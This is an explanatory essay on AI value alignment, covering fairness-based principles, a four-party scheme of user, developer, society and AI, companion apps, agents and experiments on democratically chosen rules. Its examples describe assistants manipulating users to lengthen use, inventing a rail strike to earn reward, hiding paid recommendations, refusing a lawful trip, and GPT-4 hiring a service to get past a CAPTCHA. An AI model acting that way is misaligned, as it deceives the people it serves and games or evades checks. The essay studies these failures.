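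Some people also defend voting because large groups tend to be right. By a theorem of Condorcet's, if each voter independently has a 60 per cent chance of being correct, a majority vote among three people will be correct about 65 per cent of the time, and among 101 people about 98 per cent of the time. But if each voter's chance is 40 per cent, a vote among 101 people will be correct only about 2 per cent of the time. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, worry about moral errors that a whole society shares. People in a culture that glorifies youth, for example, may be too willing to endanger the old to protect the young, and collecting more of their judgements will only reproduce the mistake. Steingrüber and Baum add that the theorem assumes a correct answer exists, while many people turn to democratic methods because they are unsure that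 one does. Fairness is therefore a stronger reason than accuracy for letting people choose.

### Alignment as the fair treatment of claims

In *A matter of principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Keeling define alignment in terms of fairness. They argue that developers should align an AI system with principles produced by a fair process.

The paper's subtitle refers to "the fair treatment of claims". In moral philosophy, a claim is usually something owed to a particular person, not just something that would be good for them to have. The girl plausibly has a claim to privacy about her beliefs, and her parents have a claim to know if she is in serious danger. A curious neighbour has no claim to know. Gabriel and colleagues had already suggested in 2024 that principles could settle how far each party's claims extend, and that these principles should come from fair public deliberation.

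Gabriel and Keeling object that rival accounts, such as alignment with intentions, rest on the wrong kind of justification. The objection is easiest to see in the girl's case. Suppose the assistant alerts her parents and she asks why. The company could reply that it intended this, or that the rule prevents harm as the company understands harm. Neither answer gives her a reason to accept the rule if she doesn't share the company's views. Gabriel and Keeling reject alignment with a ready-made moral theory on similar grounds, because it could lead to what a passage quoted by Steingrüber and Baum calls "unjust value imposition or even domination".

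Gabriel and Keeling's standard is public justification, which requires those who run an AI system to be able to justify its operation to the people it affects, whatever those people believe. A fair process makes this possible because the company doesn't have to prove that the rule is correct. It can instead say that people with the girl's interests and beliefs had a fair part in choosing it. Someone who disagrees with the rule can then accept it, as the loser of an election can accept the result without thinking the winner is the better candidate. Gabriel and Keeling also say that their account reveals overlooked ways for a system to be misaligned. One such case might be an assistant that reliably does what its makers intend and causes no obvious harm, but follows principles that the people it affects had no part in choosing.

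If a company privately wrote the same principles that a fair process would have produced, its assistant would behave the same way, and it is not obvious that anything would be wrong. One possible answer, based on Gabriel's 2020 paper, is that people's actual endorsement adds legitimacy that a good argument alone cannot supply. Gabriel also suggests there that legitimacy may not matter much for weaker systems but may be necessary for ones that make decisions at a national or international scale. In a 2022 essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he similarly applied the standard of public justification to AI that helps to shape a society's basic institutions.

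Fairness may require treating claims unequally. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk responding to Gabriel's work, draws on the philosopher John Broome, who held that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. If two patients need the same kidney and one has a claim twice as strong, a lottery giving them chances of two-thirds and one-third would respect both claims. Always giving the kidney to the stronger claimant would leave the other with nothing, however often the decision recurred. But a fair process must then measure the strength of claims, and people with different values will measure it differently. The girl's father might think her claim to privacy is weak and his claim to guide her is strong.

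Gabriel and Franklin suggest "impartial deliberation" as a way to identify principles. Researchers still have to work out through experiments how to do this in practice, and some have tried using a language model to help a divided group find common ground.

### Different norms for different settings

A fair process does not have to produce a single list of rules that applies in every situation. Gabriel and Keeling expect principles to vary with context, and other researchers at the company have made context central to their approach.

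*In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) begins with the philosopher Paul Grice's proposal that cooperative speakers give enough information, say what they have evidence for, stay relevant and speak clearly. These maxims apply to most conversations, but what they require depends on the conversation's purpose. A scientific article needs precise claims supported by other published work, a school textbook may simplify, and two scientists chatting about what to study next can reasonably follow hunches. In public debate, people also speak about their needs and identities, so sincerity matters as well as factual accuracy, and civility helps people who disagree to cooperate. Storytelling aims at originality and self-expression, and a villain's lie does not make the storyteller dishonest. A rule such as "be honest" therefore needs to be interpreted for each setting.

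Existing norms can also be unjust. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that caste-based and patriarchal societies have demanded elaborate displays of deference in the name of civility. They recommend following conventions that genuinely express respect, tolerance and consideration. This is sensible, but it requires judging local norms by a moral standard from outside the conversation, and people may disagree about that standard too.

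*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, reaches a similar position by criticizing the reliance on preferences. It proposes aligning each AI system with standards suited to its social role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in that role. We judge doctors this way, by the standards of medicine and not simply by whether they gave patients what they wanted. According to a summary by the blogger Changkun, the paper notes that people who rate AI answers are often judging whether an answer is helpful or truthful, rather than what they would want for themselves. In those cases, their ratings are evidence about norms, though developers call them preferences. The paper also warns that adding up preferences could suppress minority ways of life.

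The girl's case is easier if she is talking to a confidential counselling service or using an app that her parents installed to monitor her, because both roles have fairly clear norms about secrets. The case is harder with a general-purpose assistant, because it can act as a tutor, a friend or a search engine within the same conversation, and society has not yet settled what people may expect of it.

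Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, go further and question whether values will or should converge. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, but they state that the views are their own. They think much alignment research rests on an unstated assumption, the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", that rational people with enough time and information would agree on a single ethics. One example of such research is "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should follow what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Leibo and colleagues compare the axiom to Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but equally consistent geometry. They drop the axiom, partly because some disagreements seem to persist even when people have education, information and time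 to think.

Some Google DeepMind researchers compare a society to a patchwork quilt, an image they borrow from the philosopher Richard Rorty. The patches are communities with different values, and the stitches are the conventions, courts and habits of compromise that hold them together. In the theory of appropriateness they proposed in 2024, an AI system should act appropriately for its context instead of following universal human values. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from a comedy-writing assistant and unacceptable from one that provides technical support. An assistant that doesn't know its setting has to be acceptable in the strictest one, which they argue is why such assistants sound bland. They recommend giving AI systems more information about context, letting communities customise them, updating them as norms change, and dividing authority over them among users, developers, platforms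 and regulators.

Gabriel's approach does not need the axiom either. It requires people to agree only on principles for AI, for whatever reasons they like, while continuing to disagree about religion and the good life. Leibo and colleagues differ in thinking that stability doesn't require even this much agreement. People may keep to rules they dislike out of self-interest, habit, fear of punishment or respect for a judge. Rawls would have called an arrangement that rests only on self-interest a *modus vivendi*, a truce that lasts until one side is strong enough to break it. Leibo and colleagues also worry about one group gaining too much power, so they want institutions that keep power spread out. Their plan depends on those institutions surviving, which may be hard if AI gives one group a large advantage.

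Customisation also creates a problem for dissenters within a community. Suppose a religious school chooses an assistant that reports loss of faith to parents, and a fifteen-year-old girl tells it she no longer believes. Reporting her follows the community's norms, but she is the person who most needs protection from them. Leibo and colleagues say that communities must respect "broader societal constraints" and that rejecting universal values doesn't mean "anything goes". But someone has to decide whether those constraints protect the girl's secret, so the original disagreement returns, now between the school and the rest of society.

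### Is fairness itself a contested value?

The girl's father could object to all of this. If he believes God gave him authority over his daughter's faith, he has little reason to accept a process that gives her beliefs the same weight as his. Schuster and Kilov, following Rawls, count a moral view as reasonable only if it is coherent and compatible with basic liberal values, such as freedom of thought and tolerance. If his view fails that test, a process meant to accommodate reasonable disagreement doesn't have to include it.

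Steingrüber and Baum make the more general objection that any democratic procedure has to assume some values from the start, such as that votes should be equal or that discussion should include everyone. Some of the people affected may reasonably reject those values, which would leave the procedure without a justification and so unable to justify its results.

The theories Gabriel borrows assume that people are free and equal, and he wants the process to include everyone who is "willing to cooperate". He never claims to avoid moral assumptions. The objection therefore defeats any claim that the approach is neutral between all moral views, but it is less persuasive as a reason to choose another method, because letting experts or a company decide also rests on moral assumptions, including the large one that everyone else should live with their answer. The father loses something under a fair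 process, but he has a say in it and can go on believing and teaching what he likes.

Steingrüber and Baum also suspect that people who disagree deeply will agree only on a "lowest common normative denominator", which would be too thin to regulate an AI system. Whoever added the missing detail would again be imposing values. Role-specific norms are a partial answer, since people may agree more easily on how a medical assistant should behave than on how AI should behave in general.

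Steingrüber and Baum's most original argument is that competition could partly substitute for democracy. If an assistant refuses to buy meat for moral reasons, its user can go to a shop or use a different assistant, so nobody has coerced the user. Coercion becomes possible when one system is so dominant that people cannot easily avoid it. A variety of AI systems with different values could therefore prevent coercion without a public vote. This is a good argument about users who can choose their assistant. But competition doesn't protect a girl whose school chose the assistant for her, or people affected by someone else's assistant, such as a tenant who receives a landlord's misleading letter. Steingrüber and Baum ultimately favour a mixture of expert judgement and public participation, with safeguards against monopoly.

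### Can a company run the process?

Gabriel left open where people should vote on principles for AI, and whether individuals or states should have the votes. In practice, companies have made most of the decisions about principles. Schuster and Kilov quote Anthropic's admission that developers play an "outsized role" in choosing a model's values, since "we wrote the constitution ourselves". Anthropic responded by asking about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They agreed about most of the rules, but two groups disagreed about others, including whether AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights.

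Schuster and Kilov think even this falls short. They imagine a public that democratically chooses principles for an AI system that advises judges on sentencing. Training then turns the principles into behaviour in a way that nobody can fully predict or inspect, and the system recommends long prison terms for minor drug offences. The voters approved the principles but never had a chance to consider this result.

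Steingrüber and Baum reply that training methods are tools for giving a system its values, so nobody should expect them to choose those values democratically. A developer can use the same methods with principles from experts or from the public. This useful distinction answers some of Schuster and Kilov's criticisms, but it doesn't answer the sentencing example. Principles leave room for judgement, as Razeghi points out, so whoever interprets them during training has some of the power that the vote was supposed to give the public.

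A company that organises a vote also decides whom to ask, which options to offer, and whether to act on the result. It can choose the order of the questions too, and the votes of Ann, Bill and Cath show how much can depend on that order. The company won't necessarily cheat, but the people who lose the vote have to take its word that it didn't.

Schuster and Kilov propose a remedy modelled on public health officials and car designers, who make controversial decisions about safety without being elected. The public can reasonably accept these decisions because democratic institutions oversee them and because the decision-makers can give reasons that others can challenge. For AI, this would require outside oversight and systems that can explain their decisions. The explanations would have to describe what actually produced the behaviour, rather than excuses made up afterwards. A company could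 then reasonably organise the deliberation and train the model, as long as somebody else had the authority to decide whether the process was fair and whether the model follows its result.

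## What does alignment mean for an assistant that serves a user, a company and a society?

A company that trains an AI assistant needs money to run it, and what earns money is sometimes bad for users or society. Gabriel and colleagues include such conflicts in their definition of alignment in the report *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (April 2024). They describe alignment as a relation among four parties (the AI system, its user, its developer and society) and call an assistant misaligned if it unduly favours one of them over another.

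*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* defines an assistant as an artificial agent that people talk to in ordinary language, and whose function is to plan and carry out actions for a user, in one or more areas of life, in line with what the user expects. If a user wants a table at a restaurant, such an assistant asks what food they like, checks their calendar, searches the web and fills in the booking form. It works within goals that the user sets, and it should check with the user before doing anything surprising. Because the definition is based on function, an assistant that emails the wrong person still counts as an assistant, though a faulty one. A harmful assistant also counts, because the definition includes no moral requirement.

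All but five of the report's authors listed an affiliation with Google DeepMind or another part of Google. Groups of ethicists, engineers, designers and social scientists wrote overlapping chapters on subjects including safety, misuse, privacy, misinformation, jobs and the environment, and outside experts commented on the chapters. The authors call their method "sociotechnical speculative ethics", which means imagining how people will use technology that doesn't exist yet, while staying close to the evidence about current systems, their users and the institutions around them. They speculate because by the time anyone knows the effects of assistants for certain, it may be too late to change them.

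The authors admit that this method leaves blind spots, because they relied mainly on experts and did not consult the public. This limitation is awkward because they also argue that the public should help choose the principles.

### Four parties and eight failures

Earlier work on alignment mostly considered one AI system and one person, or one system and one group. Gabriel and Keeling, who wrote the chapter on value alignment, separate the developer from the user and both of them from society. Their list of failures has six cases in which an assistant disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, and two in which somebody is harmed and nobody gains. All eight could happen with an assistant that makes bookings:

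| Who gains | Who loses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system | The user | An assistant that scores well when its user is satisfied steers her towards package holidays, because people who want those are easy to satisfy. |
| The AI system | Society | An assistant that scores well for completed bookings invents a rail strike to get its user onto a flight, and he passes the rumour on. |
| The user | Society | An assistant holds three restaurant tables so that its user can choose at the last minute, and other diners find nothing free. |
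| The developer | The user | An assistant recommends hotels that have paid its developer, while the user thinks it is following her tastes. |
| The developer | Society | A developer skips safety tests to launch early, and its assistants flood a rail company's website until it fails for everyone. |
| Society | The user | An assistant refuses to book a trip to a lawful protest because the government considers large crowds a security risk. |
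| Nobody | The user | An assistant confuses two time zones and its user misses a flight. |
| Nobody | Society | An assistant garbles names from some languages, so people with those names lose their bookings more often than others do. |

Only the hotel example is based on one in the report.

With four parties, there are twelve ways to favour one over another, and the list leaves out six. Gabriel and Keeling explain two of the omissions. Strong privacy protections might favour the user over the developer by cutting off valuable data, but Gabriel and Keeling think this would make the assistant unprofitable rather than misaligned. A user might also frustrate the AI system's goals, but they think this doesn't matter morally in itself because they assume that such systems have no moral standing.

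As a result, the developer can be at fault in this scheme but never wronged. That is reasonable when the developer only loses profit, but less so when a user tricks an assistant into revealing the developer's confidential records, because the developer then has a legitimate complaint. The paper does say that assistants should respond to the claims of developers as well as those of users and society, but its list of failures doesn't include an assistant ignoring the developer's claims.

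The scheme also has no separate category for a business that buys another company's model and offers it to its own customers. A bank that does this is partly a user and partly a developer, and its interests may differ from those of both its customers and the laboratory that trained the model. "Society" includes the tenant who receives a landlord's misleading letter as well as the public at large. Gabriel and Keeling say it could also extend to other countries, animals and future generations, but they leave those wider claims for later work.

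### A companion app

Suppose a company sells an AI companion and earns more the longer people use it. It trains the companion with a score, s = h + wt, where h is how good raters think a reply is, from 0 to 10, t is how many extra minutes the reply will probably keep the user talking, and w is the weight the company gives each minute.

A user writes that she is going out to meet a friend. The companion could wish her a lovely time, which gets h = 8 and t = 0, or tell her that it will be lonely without her, which gets h = 5 and t = 20. If w is 0.1, the totals are 8 and 7, and training favours the first reply. If w is 0.2, the totals are 8 and 9, and training favours the second, which makes her feel guilty. Raising w from 0.1 to 0.2 is therefore enough to favour replies that keep users away from their friends, even if nobody at the company decided to do that.

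The four-party scheme shows who gains and who loses from the extra minutes. The company gains income, while the user and her friend lose an evening together. On several accounts of alignment, the companion would still count as aligned, because it does what its developer trained it to do and, if the user stays in and keeps talking, it also satisfies her revealed preferences. But its behaviour also fits the description of an AI system manipulating its user for its own goals, since it now aims for long conversations. It got that goal from the company's target, so retraining the companion will not help for long if the company keeps the target.

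The company would also gain from an honest subscription fee, so its gain isn't wrong in itself. Judging the companion requires a rule about which gains are acceptable. In their chapter on relationships, Gabriel and colleagues recommend that developers not intentionally design assistants to create emotional dependence, for example by making users believe the assistant missed them. They also want developers to test for unintended dependence. By these standards, the companion with the higher weight is misaligned.

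Correcting the fault can hurt people too. When the company behind the real companion app Replika added safety measures in 2023, some of its companions turned from warm to cold. Users said they were heartbroken, and some compared the change to losing a loved one. The paper therefore suggests involving users in such changes. A company that has let people become dependent may owe them a gradual way out, even if it should never have encouraged the dependence.

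### Who decides what is disproportionate?

Many developers have used the simpler "helpful, honest and harmless" standard, which Amanda Askell and colleagues proposed in 2021. It is based on the idea that human interests are what ultimately matter, and that honesty is valuable because it serves them. Gabriel and Keeling think this standard has worked well for chatbots but doubt it is enough for assistants that act in the world. One person's interests can conflict, as when someone's wishes are bad for their health, and so can different people's, as when an honest answer would reveal somebody else's secret. Gabriel and Keeling don't think adding up interests is always the right way to settle such conflicts, because people also have rights.

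The four-party scheme has no formula for weighing the parties, so applying it depends almost entirely on how one interprets "disproportionately". Suppose the booking assistant's developer earns £5 for recommending a hotel that costs the user £1 more than an equally good one. The scheme alone doesn't determine whether this is unfair, or whether telling the user about the payment would make it fair.

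Gabriel and Keeling would balance the claims of the user, the company and society using principles from fair public deliberation. They count laws and social norms among these principles, as well as ethical standards. The principles could differ between activities, so a society might allow paid recommendations for hotels if the assistant discloses them, but forbid them for medicines. Gabriel and Keeling claim only that methods such as deliberation and the veil of ignorance can "partially" model a fair weighing of claims, and they hope that fairer and more participatory processes will develop.

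In the meantime, they suggest, an intuitive sense of proportion will often be enough to recognise a failure. This is plausible for the companion that pretends to be lonely. It is less reassuring for close cases such as the hotel, because the developer's intuitions will usually decide them, and the developer is one of the parties whose claims need weighing.

The scheme therefore identifies the parties and the ways they can wrong one another, but leaves weighing their interests to a process that does not yet exist. It is still useful, because a team working through the eight failures has to ask who benefits from a target such as minutes of use. The team would have no reason to ask this if it checked only whether an assistant does what its user and developer intend.

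### Helping people who have not asked for help

The companion app could also fail in the opposite way if its developer decided that the user needs more friends and trained the companion to nag her about going out. Gabriel and Keeling worry that even a kind and well-informed assistant could leave people with less control over their own lives. They propose that an assistant is aligned with its user when it benefits the user, at their request and in the way they expect. The nagging companion fails this test because the user never asked for help with her social life.

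In the chapter on well-being, Gabriel and colleagues add that assistants should not harm their users' well-being, and they take no position on whether assistants should try to raise it. But avoiding harm also requires some idea of what well-being is, and philosophers have three main theories:

- On hedonism, well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. If the companion makes the user happier overall, it is good for her.
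- On desire theories, well-being is getting what one wants. The verdict then depends on whether her wish to keep talking tonight counts for more than her wish to have close friends.
- On objective list theories, some things are good for people whatever they feel about them. Deep relationships are usually on the list, so she may be worse off even if she is content.

A developer who wants to measure well-being has to choose between these theories, perhaps without noticing. One measure the paper discusses, the U-index, records the share of time a person spends in an unpleasant state. If the companion cut the user's unpleasant time from 30 to 20 per cent of her waking hours, it would look like a success, even if she had stopped seeing anyone. Other indirect measures can be misleading too. Illness near the end of life, for example, explained only 20 per cent of the variation in people's reported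 well-being in one study the paper cites.

People also adapt to the technology they use. In another cited study, people succeeded as often with deliberately worsened versions of a search system as with the original, because they changed how they searched. A developer who looked only at the success rate would not have noticed that those versions were worse.

The authors suggest several safeguards against harm that users don't notice, such as messages that warn adults after long sessions and time limits that parents can set for children. A warning message is mildly paternalistic, and it doesn't fit well with the idea that an assistant should help only on request, because people rarely ask for protection from a harm they haven't noticed. Shared decision-making, which the authors borrow from medicine, offers a partial solution. An AI companion could ask the user when she signs up whether she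 wants reminders about long sessions, and ask again from time to time. She would then have requested the reminders, although she might answer differently after six months of talking to the companion every night.

### When the assistant changes the user

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) address this last difficulty in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*. They point out that alignment research usually treats a person's goals as stable, settled in advance and independent of the AI system. Developers find out what people want, train the system to provide it, and ask people whether it has succeeded. But if the companion has gradually changed what its user wants, her approval is weak evidence that it is good for her. Kirk and colleagues use "socioaffective alignment" to describe how an AI system behaves within the social and psychological relationship it forms with its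 user. Sociotechnical work often studies conflicts between groups of people, and this approach adds conflicts within one person, such as between comfort tonight and friendships next year.

They argue that it matters little whether an AI system feels anything, because a person who believes they are in a relationship will act as if they are. People are more likely to believe this if each side's behaviour affects the other, if neither side could be replaced, and if each interaction builds on earlier ones. An assistant that remembers its user and acts for them can give the impression of all three.

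Many people already use such systems. Kirk and colleagues report that Character AI, a platform for AI companions, was receiving 20,000 queries a second, about a fifth of Google Search's volume, and that its users spent four times as long in conversations as ChatGPT's users. These figures measure use rather than harm. Some users say that a companion eases their loneliness or has helped them through suicidal thoughts, while others describe something close to addiction. By banning companions, society could therefore override the interests of some users.

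Human-like design makes attachment more likely. In their chapter on this, Gabriel and colleagues explain that people attribute human qualities to machines largely without meaning to, and that a name, a voice or a typing icon can be enough. Developers choose some human-like features deliberately, but others come from the training data, because people wrote most of it and described their feelings in it. According to one analysis cited there, about a fifth of the dialogues in commonly used sources contain something that would be misleadingly human if an AI system said it, such as a claim to have cried at a film.

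The authors recommend that assistants always identify themselves as AI. They also think assistants should not claim to have feelings or a personal history unless the user has asked for a persona and there is a good reason for it. Telling people the truth helps, but it doesn't prevent attachment. Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, recalled that his secretary had watched him write the program for months and still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

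"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" uses four values from human relationships to judge when a relationship with an assistant is inappropriate: benefit, human flourishing, autonomy and care. It warns that "frictionless" relationships could harm flourishing. A companion that always agrees gives its user no practice in living with other people's opinions and flaws, and she may come to expect the same agreement from her friends. Autonomy is at risk because the attachment goes only one way. If a friend manipulates her, she can show anger or withdraw her respect, but these responses can't hurt an AI system because it has no feelings.

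Care is mainly a duty of the developer. The report gives the example of a visually impaired man who relies on his assistant to find his way around cities, and so does not sign up for a programme that helps people do this. If the developer later withdraws the assistant, he loses his independence, while the developer may lose very little. In the report's view, developers whose users depend on them heavily take on some of the moral responsibilities of doctors and therapists, and should at least reduce the harm when they end a service. This conclusion, one of the report's more demanding, would count against a developer that closed an unprofitable product without warning, even if its contract allowed this.

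There is less evidence about how these relationships develop over months or years. Kirk and colleagues note that much of the research on how people respond to computers comes from single-session experiments. They suggest judging relationships with AI against people's basic psychological needs. One theory, which the 2024 report also discusses, lists these as autonomy, competence and relatedness, or connection with others. These needs give developers something more lasting to measure than a user's mood at the end of a conversation, but someone still has to decide what to do when a user prefers a companion that leaves those needs unmet.

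### Trusting an assistant and trusting its maker

A user who hands over a task has to trust both the assistant and its developer. Gabriel and colleagues distinguish competence trust, the belief that an assistant can do a task, from alignment trust, the belief that the assistant or its developer has the right motives and commitments towards the user. A user can have good reason for one kind of trust but not the other. The assistant that recommends paid-for hotels may be very good at booking rooms, but its user would be wrong to trust its motives.

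Some philosophers object that people can rely on a machine but can't really trust it, because trust involves beliefs about another's motives. The authors use "trust" more broadly, but they take from this objection that talk of "trustworthy AI" can distract from the people who build it.

Their aim is calibrated trust, where people trust an assistant as much as it deserves. People don't reach this automatically. According to a review they cite, trust in robots tends to start low and grow with experience, while trust in virtual assistants and other software starts high and falls. A friendly manner also makes people trust a system emotionally, which can make up for poor reliability and keep them from noticing its faults.

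The authors recommend action at three levels. Developers should design and test assistants so that people don't overestimate them. Companies should publish evidence about what their assistants can do and how they tested them, so that users need to rely less on trust. Outside bodies should check the companies, since a company's own review process may have little power when it conflicts with commercial goals. Outside checks partly answer the worry that the developer judges its own case. But an auditor can check whether a company discloses hotel commissions more easily than whether those commissions are fair, so agreed principles are still needed.

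### From assistants to agents

Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025) returned to these questions in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, a comment in *Nature*, as companies shifted their efforts from chatbots to agents that work with little human intervention. They grouped the problems under safety, relationships between people and machines, and social coordination, and also asked who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake. The four-party scheme counts the missed flight in the table as a failure in which nobody gains, but leaves open whether the user, the developer or the airline should pay for a new ticket. Legal responsibility could supply some of the incentive that the scheme lacks, because a developer that pays for its assistants' mistakes has a financial reason to prevent them.

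"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" (2024) correctly predicted that assistants would rapidly become more general and autonomous. It described the language models of the time as only partly able to plan. For example, an early version of GPT-4 worked out that it could get past a website's CAPTCHA by hiring a service, but could not set up the service without help. In 2026, an opinion article in Undark described agents that make phone calls, file work orders, create cryptocurrency wallets and move between applications.

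Several of their more specific concerns also match what has happened. OpenClaw, a system for running such agents, gives them lasting memory and broad permissions, and Undark reports that many of the people who deploy them do not understand the security implications. Gabriel and colleagues warned about this excess of trust in 2024. When they announced their report, they also asked readers to imagine millions of assistants interacting on people's behalf, and agents now have their own chatroom, Moltbook.

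Forecasts about how people's lives will change are harder to judge. Gabriel told Scientific American that agents could take over mundane tasks and leave people free for relationships, personal growth and better-informed decisions. Agents can now do many of those tasks, but companion apps compete for the same free time. The 2024 paper described its long-term concerns, such as widespread retreat from human company, as hypothetical, and a few years of use cannot confirm or refute them.

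Their concern about coordination applies even when every assistant works properly. Suppose 100 people want dinner on the same evening, the town has 100 free tables, and each person's assistant tries to hold three so that its user can choose later. The fastest 33 assistants take 99 tables. If they release the spare ones too late for anyone else to use, 66 tables stay empty and 66 people go without dinner. Everyone would do better if each assistant held one table, but each assistant can give its own user more choice by holding three. Developers could agree on a limit, or restaurants could impose one. A developer that tested one assistant with one user would see no need for a limit, because holding three tables would serve that user well.

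## Can experiments show which principles people would choose for an AI?

In 2020, Gabriel suggested that people could choose principles for AI by voting or from behind a veil of ignorance, but he could only guess what they would choose. Google DeepMind researchers have since tried both procedures with members of the public.

### A game about sharing money

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used an investment game for four players. In each round, every player receives some coins, privately decides how many to put into a shared fund, and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a "referee" divides it among the players. One player gets 10 coins a round, and the other three each get 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the group. A game lasts ten rounds, and players earn real money based on their final number of coins.

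The way the referee divides the fund affects how much players put into it. With equal shares, a player who gives one coin adds 1.6 coins to the fund but gets back only 0.4. Each player therefore does best by keeping all their coins and taking a share of what the others give. When people played under this rule, their contributions fell from round to round.

Suppose the players have 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins. The richer player gives 5 and the others give all 4, so the fund holds 17 coins and grows to 27.2. Koster and colleagues compared three simple rules for dividing it:

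| Rule | Payout to the richer player | Payout to each poorer player | Richer player's total, with the 5 coins kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares ("strict egalitarian") | 6.8 | 6.8 | 11.8 |
| By amount given ("libertarian") | 8.0 | 6.4 | 13.0 |
| By fraction of coins given ("liberal egalitarian") | 3.9 | 7.8 | 8.9 |

The fraction rule divides the fund according to the fraction of their coins each player gives, so giving 4 coins out of 4 earns twice as much as giving 5 out of 10. Of the three rules, it gives the poorer players the most in this round. But the richer player would have done better by keeping all 10 coins. The fund would then have grown to only 19.2 coins, and each poorer player would have received 6.4. In a first experiment with 756 people, poorer players quickly learned to give more under the fraction rule, while the richer players' contributions stayed flat.

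### Training a referee to win votes

Some other rule might be more popular than all three, but there are far too many possible rules to try on people. Koster and colleagues therefore did most of the searching in simulation:

1. They recorded people playing the game under many different rules, and collected 4,809 ten-round games.
2. They trained neural networks to imitate these people. Each "virtual player" received the coins, contributions and payouts of everyone in the group, and predicted how many coins a person in its place would give next.
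3. They used reinforcement learning to train another network, the referee, to win the votes of the virtual players.
4. They tested the referee on new people, added the new games to their data, and repeated the process.

In early trials, people's votes had depended most on their payouts relative to the coins they started with. The researchers therefore gave each virtual player a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1.4(a − b)) of voting for rule A over rule B, where a and b are the player's total payouts under the two rules, each divided by the number of coins the player receives per round. If all ten rounds went like the one in the table, a poorer virtual player would choose the fraction rule over equal shares with a probability of about 97 per cent, and the richer player would do so with a probability of about 2 per cent.

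The referee's inputs were the coins each player had received and given in the current round, and its output was four shares that added up to one. At each of 10,000 training steps, the researchers simulated 512 games under the referee and 512 under a rival rule, calculated the expected votes, and adjusted the referee to win more of them. The rival was the fraction rule, which had won a tournament between blends of the three simple rules. The tournament produced none of the majority cycles that Condorcet described.

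The referee ended up with a stricter version of the fraction rule. It paid people roughly according to the fraction of their coins they gave, but returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. Koster and colleagues describe this as combining ideas from across the political spectrum, because it compensates people for starting with less and punishes free riders. They could describe the rule in words because they had deliberately built the referee without memory, so its decisions depended only on the current round.

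### How people voted

In the main test, new groups played one game under the AI-designed rule and one under a simple rule, without having either rule explained to them. They then voted for the rule they wanted to use in four more paid rounds. The AI-designed rule won 513 of 776 votes against equal shares (66 per cent), 450 of 740 against the amount rule (61 per cent), and 951 of 1,744 against the fraction rule (54.5 per cent).

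A preprint of the study, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), breaks these votes down by how many coins the poorer players had:

| Coins for each poorer player | Votes for the AI-designed rule against equal shares | Against the amount rule | Against the fraction rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | 62% | 44% |
| 4 | 70% | 67% | 52% |
| 6 | 63% | 58% | 58% |
| 8 | 69% | 58% | 51% |
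| 10 (all equal) | 71% | 60% | 65% |

The result looks less impressive in the last column. In the four kinds of group with unequal players, the AI-designed rule won 711 of 1,396 votes against the fraction rule, or 51 per cent. Most of its lead came from groups in which everyone had 10 coins, where the fraction rule and the amount rule are identical. (The votes in this column add up to 1,768, not 1,744. Using 1,768 would make the overall share 53.8 per cent.) So in the harder case of unequal players, a rule from political philosophy did about as well as the one the AI system found.

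The AI-designed rule did better against human referees. Koster and colleagues recruited 61 people who had already played the game, trained them on virtual players for up to an hour, and paid them £2 for each vote they won. Another 244 people then played in groups of four, with 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins, under a human referee in one game and the AI referee in the other, without knowing which was which. The AI referee won 62.4 per cent of the votes. The human referees were more lenient towards richer players who gave little, and they rewarded poorer players less for generosity. Unlike the AI referee, they could take earlier rounds into account, but they had practised on only a few games.

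The researchers also trained a referee without human data, using simulated players that tried to maximise their own income. In unequal groups, this referee paid nearly everything to the three poorer players. In the worked round, that would have given them about 9.1 coins each. But real players with 10 coins soon stopped giving, and everyone ended up with less. In a direct vote among 736 people, 57.2 per cent preferred the referee trained on human behaviour to this one.

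In *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) tried a different training method on the same game. They started from a random rule and trained the referee to win votes against copies of itself, collecting new human games after each stage. After seven stages, the referee reached a similar rule using about a quarter of the data. This rule won 54.3 per cent of votes against the fraction rule, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p < 0.06). The similarity suggests that the first result did not depend on one training method, but many of the same researchers ran both studies, so it is weaker evidence than a replication by another group.

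### Choosing a principle before knowing your position

The players in these games knew whether they were rich or poor when they voted. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) studied what changes when people don't know this. They recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom for five online studies and analysed the choices of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

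Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees in separate fields, some dense and others sparse. Participants expected a bonus for every tree in their harvest. Each chose one of two principles for an AI assistant that would help with the harvest. Under the first, the assistant collected as many trees as possible, which meant working in the dense fields and helping the players who were already best placed. Under the second, it helped the players who were worst off at the start. Half of the participants knew which field they had when they chose. The rest chose behind a veil of ignorance and learned their position only afterwards.

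The other three players were computer programs, although in every study but one the researchers told participants that they were people. The studies varied in other ways too:

| Study | What was different | People analysed | Effect of the veil on choosing to help the worst-off (odds ratio) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 209 | 9.3 | 2.7 to 37.6 |
| 2 | Larger repeat | 776 | 2.6 | 1.5 to 4.5 |
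| 3 | Real-time video game | 707 | 2.2 | 1.2 to 4.0 |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 213 | 4.5 | 1.4 to 16.8 |
| 5 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 196 | Not significant | (p = 0.21) |

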